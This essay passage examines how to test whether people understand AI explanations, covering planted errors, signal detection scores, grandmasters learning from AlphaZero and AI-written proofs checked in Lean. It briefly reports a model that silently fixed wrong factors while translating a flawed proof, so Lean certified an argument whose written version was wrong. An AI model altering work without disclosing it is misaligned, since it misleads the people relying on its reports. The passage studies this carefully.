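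The range from 89% to 38% shows that a tester can make the same test easy or hard by moving a planted error or rewording one sentence, so a detection rate means little by itself. It is more useful for comparing two groups who looked for the same errors.

### What the person has to know

An AI explanation can be wrong in more ways than a text about opinion polls, because it is supposed to describe a model. It may contradict itself or the facts of the case. It may be consistent but give a false reason for the output. Or it may accurately describe a faulty model. The lender could plant each of these errors.

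| What is wrong | Example | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation contradicts itself or the case | According to the letter, A has 800 euros left, the minimum is 700, and A is therefore below it | How to compare the two numbers, or what A put in the application if the conflict is with the case |
| The explanation is consistent but false | The letter gives A's income of 2,400 euros as the reason, because the lender requires 2,500 | How the model treated other people, such as an approved applicant who earns 1,900 |
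| The explanation is accurate but the model is faulty | A programmer has reversed a condition by mistake, and a letter correctly gives a missed payment as a reason for approving someone | How lending ought to work |

A customer can't catch the false letter about income without seeing other decisions, so a tester has to show the customer a few before counting acceptance of the letter as a failure. A customer needs no more information about the model to catch the reversed condition, but someone who has never thought about credit may find nothing odd in that letter.

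Familiarity also affected results in the reading research. In *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?*, children spotted familiar falsehoods more easily than contradictions between unfamiliar statements. This advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for familiarity.

The tester also has to ask what is wrong, because a single "there is a problem" checkbox doesn't show whether the person found a fault in the explanation or in the model. A customer who objects to the approval letter has found a fault in the model, but should still be able to recognise that the letter describes the model correctly.

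### Does the output follow from the explanation?

Studies of AI explanations have mostly tested for contradictions by asking people to check an output. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) showed people some facts about an alien, a set of rules and a recommendation, and asked whether the recommendation was right. In one item, the alien is coughing on a weekend. Under one rule, coughing is a sign of windy weather, and under another, the right food for a windy weekend is fruit and grains, so the person has to check whether the recommended ingredients are fruit and grains. Other items were about medicines. Because the items were about aliens, people couldn't rely on their own knowledge of food or medicine. The recommendation followed from the rules in half of the items.

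Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people and analysed answers from 452, mainly excluding those who had failed practice questions. More complicated rules slowed people down but had little effect on their accuracy. Each additional line added three to four seconds. The researchers were surprised that people took about 12 to 15 seconds longer when the rules gave an intermediate idea a name, such as "windy", instead of repeating its definition wherever it applied.

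*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested people on this check, forward simulation and a counterfactual task, in which they judged whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter whether a recommendation was right. Checking usually took longer than predicting, by 4 to 16 seconds across the six experiments. People also tended to be more accurate at checking, but a guess there is right half the time, whereas predicting meant choosing categories from a list. They were least accurate at the counterfactual task.

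These tasks show whether a person can read and apply rules, which is necessary for finding a contradiction. But the researchers wrote the rules by hand, with no model behind them, so nobody could discover that a rule was false or missing. The results also describe people who were already fairly good at the task. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, again mostly because the others failed the practice questions.

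### Counting false alarms

A test of error finding needs sound explanations as well as flawed ones, because someone who objects to everything will find every error. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, takes both into account. A hit is a flawed explanation that the person flags, and a false alarm is a sound one that the person flags. The measure of how well the person tells them apart is

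d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, while z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Someone who flags flawed and sound explanations equally often has a d′ of 0.

Suppose two customers each read ten flawed and ten sound letters.

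| Customer | Flawed letters flagged | Sound letters flagged | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags freely | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.84 − 0 | 0.84 |
| Flags sparingly | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.25 − (−1.28) | 1.53 |

The customer who flags sparingly finds fewer errors but is better at telling flawed letters from sound ones. If this customer flagged more letters until they also found eight errors, they could expect two or three false alarms instead of five, assuming that people's doubts about flawed and sound letters follow normal distributions with equal spread. A lender that loses much more from a missed error than from a needless check may still want people to flag freely, but it can ask them to do that, whereas making them better at recognising errors is much harder.

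Twenty letters give only a rough score. If the first customer had flagged one fewer sound letter and the second customer one more, both would have a d′ of about 1.1. The formula also fails when someone flags all or none of the letters of one kind, because z is then infinite. Testers commonly avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates.

In the reading experiment, students were worse at recognising contradictions after reading three paragraphs than after reading one. Pooling all students' answers gives a d′ of about 1.8 for the short texts and 0.9 for the long ones. Greater caution about calling anything a contradiction doesn't seem to explain the difference, because it should also have reduced false alarms. On sound texts, students wrongly flagged one of the last two sentences 15% of the time after one paragraph and 19% of the time after three.

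A person may also flag a flawed letter for a bad reason, such as disliking its tone. The tester can ask what the letter should have said instead and give credit only for a correction that fits. Glenberg and colleagues required an explanation, which served the same purpose, although all but one of the students who named the right sentences could justify their choice.

### Missing an error or keeping quiet about it

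A person may notice an error without mentioning it. Winograd and Johnston (1980), in *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, asked 20 sixth-graders to comment on stories supposedly written by other children. The planted error in one story, about a trip to the circus, was a sentence in the middle about a dish falling off a dinner table and breaking. The researchers asked up to ten follow-up questions, including whether any sentences didn't fit. Five of the nine stronger readers and two of the 11 weaker ones mentioned the error in all four stories.

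Winograd and Johnston had planned to study how background knowledge helps readers, but ended up doubting the method. They list a dozen reasons why a reader might not report an error. A child may hesitate to criticise an adult's material, assume that the writer made a slip, or expect a later sentence to clear things up. Some children had also found a sensible reading of a sentence the researchers considered absurd. In one story they apparently took the teacher to be at Sunday school, so the supposed error fitted the story.

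*Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing* (Baker and Anderson, 1981) describes an earlier experiment of Baker's in which college students correctly identified only 38% of the confusing sections in a set of passages, even after learning that there were some. Their recall and their comments on their reading showed that many had dealt with the problems as they read, either by making inferences that resolved a confusion or by deciding that it was too trivial to bother with.

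Suppose the lender's letter reads, "You have 800 euros left, which is above the 1,000 we require." A may assume that "above" is a slip for "below" and tell the tester that everything is clear. A has understood the refusal better than a customer who flags the sentence but can't work out what it should have said. Asking A to restate the reason for the refusal would show that A had mentally corrected the error.

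### Telling people to look for errors

Warning people that some explanations contain errors is the obvious remedy for silence, but it changes what the test measures. The test then shows whether people can find an error when they search for one, rather than whether they check an explanation in the first place. A test without a warning is closer to the situation of the lender's customers, who get no warning with their letters.

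A warning can also tell people what to count as an error. In *Children's ability to adjust their standards for evaluating comprehension* (1981), 144 children aged 8 and 10 listened to essays that contained either false statements or inconsistencies. Children who were told only that some essays had problems found few of them. Those who were told to expect either false statements or inconsistencies, and were given examples, found more. Which kind of problem was easier to find varied with the instructions, apparently because the warning changed the standard by which the children judged the essays.

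Warnings don't always have an effect. Baker and Anderson warned half of 90 college students about inconsistencies, and the warning made no difference on any measure. Baker and Anderson suggest that all the students were already reading carefully because they expected questions afterwards. If that is right, announcing a test can act as a warning, even when the tester doesn't mention errors.

Baker and Anderson also used a measure that didn't require students to report anything. Their computer showed the text one sentence at a time and recorded how long each sentence stayed on the screen. In one passage, a sentence describes a textile industry as government-owned, just after another described all industries as private. Students spent longer on sentences that conflicted with the rest of the passage, and returned to them more often. A lender could use the same method with a letter on its website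 to find which sentences made a customer pause, but it would still have to ask the customer why.

A tester can get some of the benefits of both approaches by giving the warning after a first reading. The customer first reads the letter for an ordinary purpose, such as deciding what to do before applying again, and says whether anything was unclear. The tester then says that the letter may contain an error and asks the customer to look for it. The tester should record the two results separately, because the customer would probably have missed at home any errors found only after the warning.

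The tester affects how many errors people expect, even without telling them how many there are. Someone who has just found three errors in six letters will read the seventh with suspicion. Real letters presumably contain fewer errors, so people are likely to flag a smaller share of them outside the test.

### False reasons for right answers

A consistent but false explanation is harder to catch, especially if the AI's answer is correct. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Katelyn Morrison and co-authors asked 136 people to identify bird species with help from an AI that sometimes gave correct advice with an incorrect explanation. They found that imperfect explanations and people's expertise both influenced how people relied on the AI and how well they did with its help.

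Testers can't tell whether someone noticed the planted error just from whether they accept the AI's answer. A birdwatcher may notice that the explanation describes the wrong beak but still accept the species because they recognised the bird from its wings. The tester has to ask whether the explanation is correct separately from whether the person accepts the identification.

Language models can write convincing reasons for wrong answers, and these may also contain contradictions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and co-authors tested 308 people who answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Some readers seem to react to contradictions, but this study also measured reliance, so it can't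 show how many could have said what was wrong.

To test many people on many errors, a researcher needs a way to produce the errors. *Conversational Explanations* describes one, although its purpose was to train a program to catch false statements in a chatbot's answers. Students picked 250 correct sentences about machine learning from their class notes and wrote 250 incorrect ones based on them. GPT-4 Turbo wrote another 500 correct sentences, about explanation methods, and altered them to be incorrect. Experts checked the model's sentences. After training on most of the collection, the program correctly classified 79.5% of the sentences held back for testing, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

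That result should make testers a little cautious about errors made this way. The program may have learned something about machine learning, or it may have learned the habits of the people and the model that altered the sentences, such as adding "always" or "never". People taking the test could use the same clues. A tester can check for this by showing the sentences to people who know nothing about the subject. If they do better than chance, the wording is revealing the errors.

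Participants may also come to believe the false explanations planted in a test. In the architecture study by Spitzer and colleagues, people seemed to learn false reasons from incorrect explanations. A tester who uses real material, such as a lender's own rules, should tell participants afterwards which explanations were false and give the correct ones.

### Faulty models

If the model is faulty and the explanation accurate, people can often find the fault without reading the explanation. Julius Adebayo and co-authors planted bugs in image classifiers for *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). Participants saw a model's labels for pictures of dogs, along with heatmaps, and judged the model. They failed to identify defective models from the heatmaps and relied mainly on the labels. Judging a model by its labels is sensible, since a classifier that labels a poodle as a beagle is defective,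 but such judgments don't show whether anyone understood a heatmap.

*Conversational Explanations* used a test that rules out this shortcut. People had to choose the best of three image classifiers that had made identical decisions, so only the explanations could help. The 60 participants took the test twice. In between, a third of them discussed the explanations with a chatbot trained for that purpose, a third discussed them with an untrained version of it, and a third read about the explanations on their own. Those who had used the trained chatbot did best.

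A person who guesses still has one chance in three of picking the right model. Someone who understands very little can also often succeed by choosing the model whose heatmap best covers the object in the picture, because a model that relies on the background is likely to fail when the background changes. But they could do this while wrongly believing that the coloured areas show where the model is most certain. This strategy would also lead people to reject an accurate model that uses a cue they hadn't thought of. To detect it, the tester can ask people to explain their choice, or include a case where the heatmap that best covers the object belongs to the worse model.

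Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee that people will recognise a fault. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and co-authors watched 11 data scientists explore a model with common explanation tools, and then surveyed 197 more. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a suspicious jump in the model's predictions at that age. Some participants came up with reasons why such patterns made sense instead of questioning the data. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Seeing how a model works doesn't solve the problem either. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its most obvious mistake.

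In other cases the explanation doesn't show the error. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and co-authors trained models to rely on irrelevant image features, such as a blurred background. They then tested whether three types of explanation, including feature attributions, would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for features that are hard to see, like the blur. Feature attributions sometimes also pointed to an irrelevant feature that the model wasn't using.

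A person could read such a heatmap correctly and still fail to find the fault. So before using a faulty model in a test, the tester should show its explanations to a few specialists, tell them what the fault is, and ask whether they can see it. If they can't, a low score from anyone else is evidence about the explanation rather than the person's understanding. If they can, the tester should also show them explanations of a sound model, without saying which model each explanation comes from, because people who know what fault to look for may see it where it doesn't exist.

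## How can understanding be tested when no examiner knows the answer?

A tester who plants an error knows where it is, and a lender that asks customers to predict its model's decisions can look them up. But if a chess program finds a plan that no grandmaster would have considered, or a language model proves a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove, no examiner knows enough to write the answer key, so the tester has to get it from another source.

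| Source of the key | What it certifies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own choices on new cases | The person can predict what the system will do | Whether the system is right, and whether the person knows why it made that choice |
| A formal proof checker | A statement in a formal language follows from the axioms | Whether that statement says what people meant, and whether anyone knows why it is true |
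| Outcomes in the world | The person's prediction came true or their plan worked | Whether it worked for the reason the person had in mind |

Simulation tests use the system's own choices as the answer key. That is enough when the aim is to understand the system, but if the system is supposed to teach a subject, a learner who matches its choices may also be copying its mistakes.

Predictions can be marked against real outcomes, which don't depend on the AI being right, but outcomes can be slow and incomplete. Suppose a lender's model finds a spending pattern that predicts repayment and that no banker had noticed. A loan officer studies an explanation of the pattern and predicts which of 100 new borrowers will repay. The lender has to wait a year or more to mark the predictions. If 90 of the borrowers repay, an officer who predicted repayment for everyone would be right 90% of the time without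 having learned anything. The lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't mark predictions about them.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether four top grandmasters could learn concepts from it that human chess lacks. To find these concepts, the researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that helped a weaker version of the program learn and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

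For each concept, they collected positions in which AlphaZero's plan relied on it. The grandmasters worked with these positions in three phases.

1. They chose a move in each of 12 or 16 positions, four for each concept.
2. They saw the same positions again, now with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They chose moves in new positions that used the same concepts.

The players never saw a name or description of any concept. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

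| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The study reports the last two changes as 16% and 6%. The 6% would be correct if the fourth player had solved 7 of 16 positions in the last phase, but the study reports 7 of 15.

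All four players improved, though the fourth found only one more move than before. The first player's result is the most striking, with all five correct answers in the second set. That would happen only about 2% of the time if the player had learned nothing and the two sets were equally hard. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But their counts show eight rises and two falls, for a net gain of 11 positions, which implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant at that minimum, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

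The lack of a control group is a bigger problem, because the gain could have other causes. The researchers assigned positions to the two sets at random, but with only four per concept in each set, one set can easily be harder than the other. The players may also have needed time to warm up, or they may have learned to expect strange moves without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility but consider it less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas.

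A second group of grandmasters could have settled the matter by studying random positions from AlphaZero's games between the two sets. The researchers made this comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much more when trained on positions for a specific concept than on random ones. They present the results with people only as a proof of concept. The study shows that testers can measure learning even when no one can state what there is to learn, and it gives some evidence that the grandmasters learned it.

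Matching AlphaZero's move doesn't show that a player knew the reason for it. In one position, a grandmaster put the bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn exposes Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. A player could choose AlphaZero's first bishop move without foreseeing the pawn's advance or the queen sacrifice.

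In a better test, players might see the position after the queen sacrifice, but with the pawn back on its original square, and judge who stands better. AlphaZero could supply that answer too. The researchers suggest a similar approach for teaching, in which players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds.

An explain-back would be much harder to mark. The grandmasters wrote down their thinking, but nobody has a correct description of the concepts to compare it with. Schut and colleagues warn that even their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

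### Seven kinds of question about a proof

A mathematical proof gives the reasons for its conclusion, so a tester can ask about them directly. In *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (2012), Mejia-Ramos and co-authors set out seven facets of understanding a proof. The first three concern individual statements, and the other four the proof as a whole. The model extends an earlier one for high school geometry.

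The questions in the table are about this short theorem and its proof.

- Theorem: if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 for every real number x ≥ −1.
- Proof: p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1. Their product is therefore not negative.

| Facet | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | Does the theorem claim anything about p(−2)? | No, because −2 is less than −1 |
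| Logical status of statements and proof framework | Does the proof assume that x ≥ −1, or establish it? | It assumes it |
| Justification of claims | Why is (x − 1)² never negative? | A real number multiplied by itself is never negative |
| Summary through high-level ideas | What is the main idea? | Write p(x) as a product of factors whose signs are easy to determine |
| Modular structure | Which part of the proof works for every x, and which needs the condition? | The factorisation works for every x, but the sign of x + 1 depends on the condition |
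| Transfer of ideas or methods | Use the same method to show that x³ − 3x + 2 ≥ 0 when x ≥ −2 | It equals (x − 1)²(x + 2), and neither factor is negative |
| Illustration with examples | Follow the proof for x = 3 | (3 − 1)² × (3 + 1) = 16, which is also what the original expression gives |

Researchers on a project listed in the grant database Grantome used the model to develop tests for three proofs. They began with open questions, which a small sample of mathematics students answered in interviews.

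A teacher who knows the proof can mark all seven answers. If the proof is a new one written by an AI and nobody has understood it, a computer can still mark some of them. It can do the arithmetic for an example, and if the reader writes the answer to the transfer question in a formal language, a proof checker can check whether it is valid. But the checker can't determine whether the reader used the same method, or whether a one-sentence summary picks out the main idea.

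### Certified before anyone has understood it

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

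Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, but not that the formal theorem is the one people wanted. If someone typed x ≥ 1 instead of x ≥ −1 in the example above, Lean would accept a correct proof of the narrower claim. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal problem statements matched the originals.

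A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the same proof written in ordinary language is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof of the theorem about p(x) that wrongly used the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof, so Lean certified the theorem even though the written argument was wrong.

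They also found mismatches in a much harder case. In September, OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. One estimate in the paper bounds one function using four extra derivatives of another. The closest counterpart in the Lean code needs five because the code calculates its estimate differently. A reader could therefore explain correctly why four are enough in the paper, even though Lean never checked that step.

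Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Testers therefore can't use the Lean code as the answer key for questions about the paper's reasoning until someone has compared the two.

Mathematicians who have tried to read the AI's papers mostly found them hard to understand. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans" but could help the field after serious rewriting. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians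 in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee recounts that, after the October release, a colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

These are self-reports, and none of these people took a comprehension test. Some also had grievances against OpenAI, and Maynard had signed a statement criticising AI companies. Still, people tend to overrate their understanding of complicated things, so an expert who says they don't understand a proof is more believable than one who says they do.

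Useful results are not evidence of understanding either, as the number theorist Dongryul Kim's case shows. OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, let him avoid several technical complications, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Yet in late November he still didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. If the theorem is correct, Kim can build on it without understanding the proof, as an engineer uses a formula from a handbook.

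Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the papers he discusses could do many new things with them. That suggests a more demanding test, in which the reader of a new proof is given a problem that the theorem doesn't solve but its method might. Lean can check the solution even if no examiner has understood the original proof. The tester would also have to ask where the solution uses the proof's idea, since the reader may have found another way. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), Stan Letovsky describes studying how programmers understand software by using transcripts of them thinking aloud as they maintained it. Recordings of mathematicians adapting a proof could provide similar evidence.

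Some proofs are too long for anyone to take such a test. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker, which doesn't require anyone to read the whole argument, and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

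DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to separating solving from understanding in this way. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic in which they call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution", they argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising its proof until it becomes part of their shared knowledge. A tester can look for the ability to criticise and generalise a proof, but a community may take years to show it, so it is of little use for finding out within a month whether one person has understood a proof.

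### When one AI explains, asks and marks

People can ask an AI to explain papers they find unreadable. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) reports that someone asked Claude for a better-written version of one of OpenAI's papers and got one. The AI could easily write comprehension questions about its version and mark the answers too.

OpenAI has already given one model several of these jobs. In August, the company released ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated the arguments into Lean and narrated its own thinking. Lean's checker is the only part of this process that doesn't depend on the model or the people working with it.

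If the AI that wrote an explanation also sets the test, it could reward people for sharing its mistakes. Suppose it explains the theorem about p(x) with the faulty factors (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asks why the product is never negative when x ≥ −1. Its expected answer is that neither factor is negative. A reader who repeats this gets full marks, while one who objects that x − 1 is negative when x = 0 is marked down. The questions may also have the same gaps as the explanation. An AI that left the rule about missed payments out of the lender's letter would be unlikely to ask about it.

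Anyone can check the answers to some questions without the AI. For example, at x = 0 the original expression for p(x) equals 1, while the product of the faulty factors is −1. A tester who includes a few calculations like this can catch a bad explanation before blaming the reader. This works for examples and formal proofs, but not for a question about the main idea.

The tester can also divide the jobs among different systems. Similarly, Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, exists in several programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Two language models probably give less protection, because they may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. When their answers differ, someone still has to decide which is right. Lee asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the October release, and its answer described at least one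 high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". That was a reason to look more closely at the result, but it didn't settle whether the proof was wrong.

A second opinion is more useful if it points to something people can check. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. It identified an estimate that used four derivatives in the paper and the lines of code that used five, and the researchers could confirm the difference by reading both. An AI examiner could likewise be required to cite the step in the proof that makes an answer right or wrong.

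Testers can also have the AI mark answers about a proof that experts already understand, then compare its marks with the experts' marks, as they would for explain-backs. The answers should include some that repeat a mistake from the AI's explanation and some that correct it. If the AI gives higher marks to the answers that repeat the mistake, its marks can't be trusted on a new proof. If it passes, it may still do worse on new mathematics, where it has no textbook account of the proof to draw on.

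## Do the tests agree with one another?

Suppose the lender gives 100 customers a prediction test, an explain-back and a letter with a planted error. If all three measure understanding of the model, customers who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity. It matters because testers can't observe understanding directly, so they can't check a single test against it.

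Researchers usually express agreement as a correlation, which is 1 if two tests put people in the same order and 0 if the scores are unrelated. Reading research gives an idea of how much agreement to hope for. In *Differential lexical predictors of reading comprehension in fourth graders*, 292 children took four reading comprehension tests, and the correlations between tests ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

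Even strong agreement doesn't show what the tests measure. One of the vocabulary tests in the same study correlated with the four comprehension tests at 0.58 to 0.65, almost as strongly as they did with one another. The lender's three tests might likewise agree because people who read and write well score higher on all of them. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who set out the idea of convergent validity in 1959, therefore also wanted a test to agree less with tests of other things than with tests of the same thing.

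### A rule that nobody could know beforehand

Baer and colleagues gave 200 people two tests and a questionnaire about the same simulated AI. Each question showed a jagged line made of 200 points, and the AI had classified the line as Class A or Class B. The line was a random walk, which drifts up and down by chance, with one bump added over 30 of the points. An upward bump meant Class A and a downward bump meant Class B.

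The bump was hard to see because the random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size. A heatmap over the line marked the bump's location but didn't reveal the answer, because the bump could be anywhere in either class and the colours didn't show which way it pointed. Prior knowledge didn't help either, since the lines didn't represent anything and the axes had no labels.

Baer and colleagues generated the lines and their classes themselves, without a real model, so they knew the rule and could control exactly how correct the heatmaps were. One group saw heatmaps centred on the bump. For the other three groups, the researchers slid the heatmap sideways so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the bump and the rest marked an irrelevant stretch beside it.

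Participants predicted the class of 20 lines and learned after each one what the AI had decided. They then predicted 20 new lines without feedback, described the pattern they thought the AI used, and rated five statements about the explanations.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy on the 20 new lines | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
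| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Few participants scored near the average of 69.0%. With fully correct heatmaps, scores formed two clusters, one high and one near the 50% expected from guessing. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 right. Less correct heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who caught on, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

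Accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower in the 85% group than in the 100% group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a drop of 10 points, or two more mistakes in 20, would be large enough to matter. Their data don't establish that accuracy dropped, but they don't rule out a 10-point drop either. The data did rule out a drop that large between the 70% and 55% groups, but people in the 70% group were already so close to guessing that they had little room to get worse.

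### Predicting the AI and naming its rule

The two tests largely agree about whole groups, since people did much worse at both prediction and description with the less correct heatmaps. The tests agree less about individuals. The table covers the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps.

| Predictions | Named the rule | Named a wrong rule | Named none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% correct | 12 | 9 | 2 | 23 |
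| Below 80% | 2 | 22 | 4 | 28 |

If naming the rule counts as a pass, 12 people passed both tests and 26 failed both, so the tests agreed on 38 people. Two unrelated tests with the same pass rates would agree on about 27. The correlation between the two results is about 0.5, which is lower than for the reading tests, although reducing scores to pass or fail tends to lower a correlation.

Of the 14 people who could name the rule, 12 could also predict with it, but only 12 of the 23 good predictors could name it. Naming the rule was a poorer guide to prediction when the heatmaps were 85% correct, as only 8 of the 17 people who named it reached 80% on the prediction test. This may be partly because someone who knows that the bump decides the class can still predict wrongly when the heatmap is off to one side.

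Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the opposite mismatch. Heatmaps helped people learn about some of the image features a classifier was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. A person may know that a feature matters without knowing how much it matters relative to everything else in the image, whereas in the task with the lines only one feature mattered.

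### How many people pass by luck?

Before asking what the 11 good predictors who didn't name the rule had learned, it is worth checking that they weren't just lucky. Each of the 20 questions had two possible answers, so a guesser gets 10 right on average. The chance that a guesser gets at least k right is

P(at least k) = [C(20, k) + C(20, k + 1) + … + C(20, 20)] ÷ 2²⁰

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. A guesser gets 14 or more right about 6% of the time and 16 or more about 0.6% of the time. If all 51 people had guessed, about three of them would have reached 14, but most likely none would have reached 16. Luck therefore can't explain 11 people who scored at least 16 without naming the rule. With a pass mark of 14, a few of the passes could easily have been luck.

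The same 80% pass mark means something quite different on a shorter test. The last column is for a person who has learned the rule well enough to answer correctly 90% of the time.

| Two-way questions | Right answers needed for 80% | Guessers who pass | People with a 90% success rate who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 92% |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 93% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 96% |
| 40 | 32 | less than 0.01% | 98% |

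People near the pass mark are hard to classify on any of these tests. Someone whose true success rate is 80% gets at least 16 of 20 right only 63% of the time. If that person took two equally hard versions of the test, they would pass one and fail the other almost half the time (2 × 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.47). Two tests will therefore sometimes disagree, even if both measure the same thing.

### A habit or understanding without words

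The 11 may have picked up a usable habit of linking a certain shape under the coloured area with Class A, without forming a correct idea of how the AI decides. Or they may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words, which is plausible for an abstract pattern with no familiar name. Under the ability view, they had shown one ability that belongs to understanding but not another.

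Across the study, participants' wrong answers included a trend, the variance of the line and the position of the coloured area. None of these could have told the classes apart, because upward and downward bumps were the same size and appeared at random places. So anyone who gave one of these answers and still got 16 right was probably using something better than what they wrote down. That fits both readings, but it counts against the idea that they had applied a wrong rule that happened to work.

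The scoring of the descriptions adds some doubt. Two coders agreed on 173 of the 200 answers (kappa = 0.745) and settled the rest by discussion. Baer and colleagues note that even a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct, so some people may have got credit for using the word without much thought. Others may have meant the right thing but phrased it badly.

A tester could learn more by asking people to draw a line that the AI would put in Class A and to mark where the heatmap would fall. Someone who understood but couldn't put it into words could do this, while someone who only recognised familiar shapes might fail. The tester could also change part of the line outside the coloured area and ask whether the AI's decision would change.

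With a rule this simple, the two readings may differ little. A person who reliably connects an upward bump under the colours with Class A has learned most of the rule. The readings differ more for the lender's model. A customer who has learned to connect high debts with refusal will predict many decisions correctly, but will be wrong about someone who has high debts and a much higher income.

### Do ratings agree with the tests?

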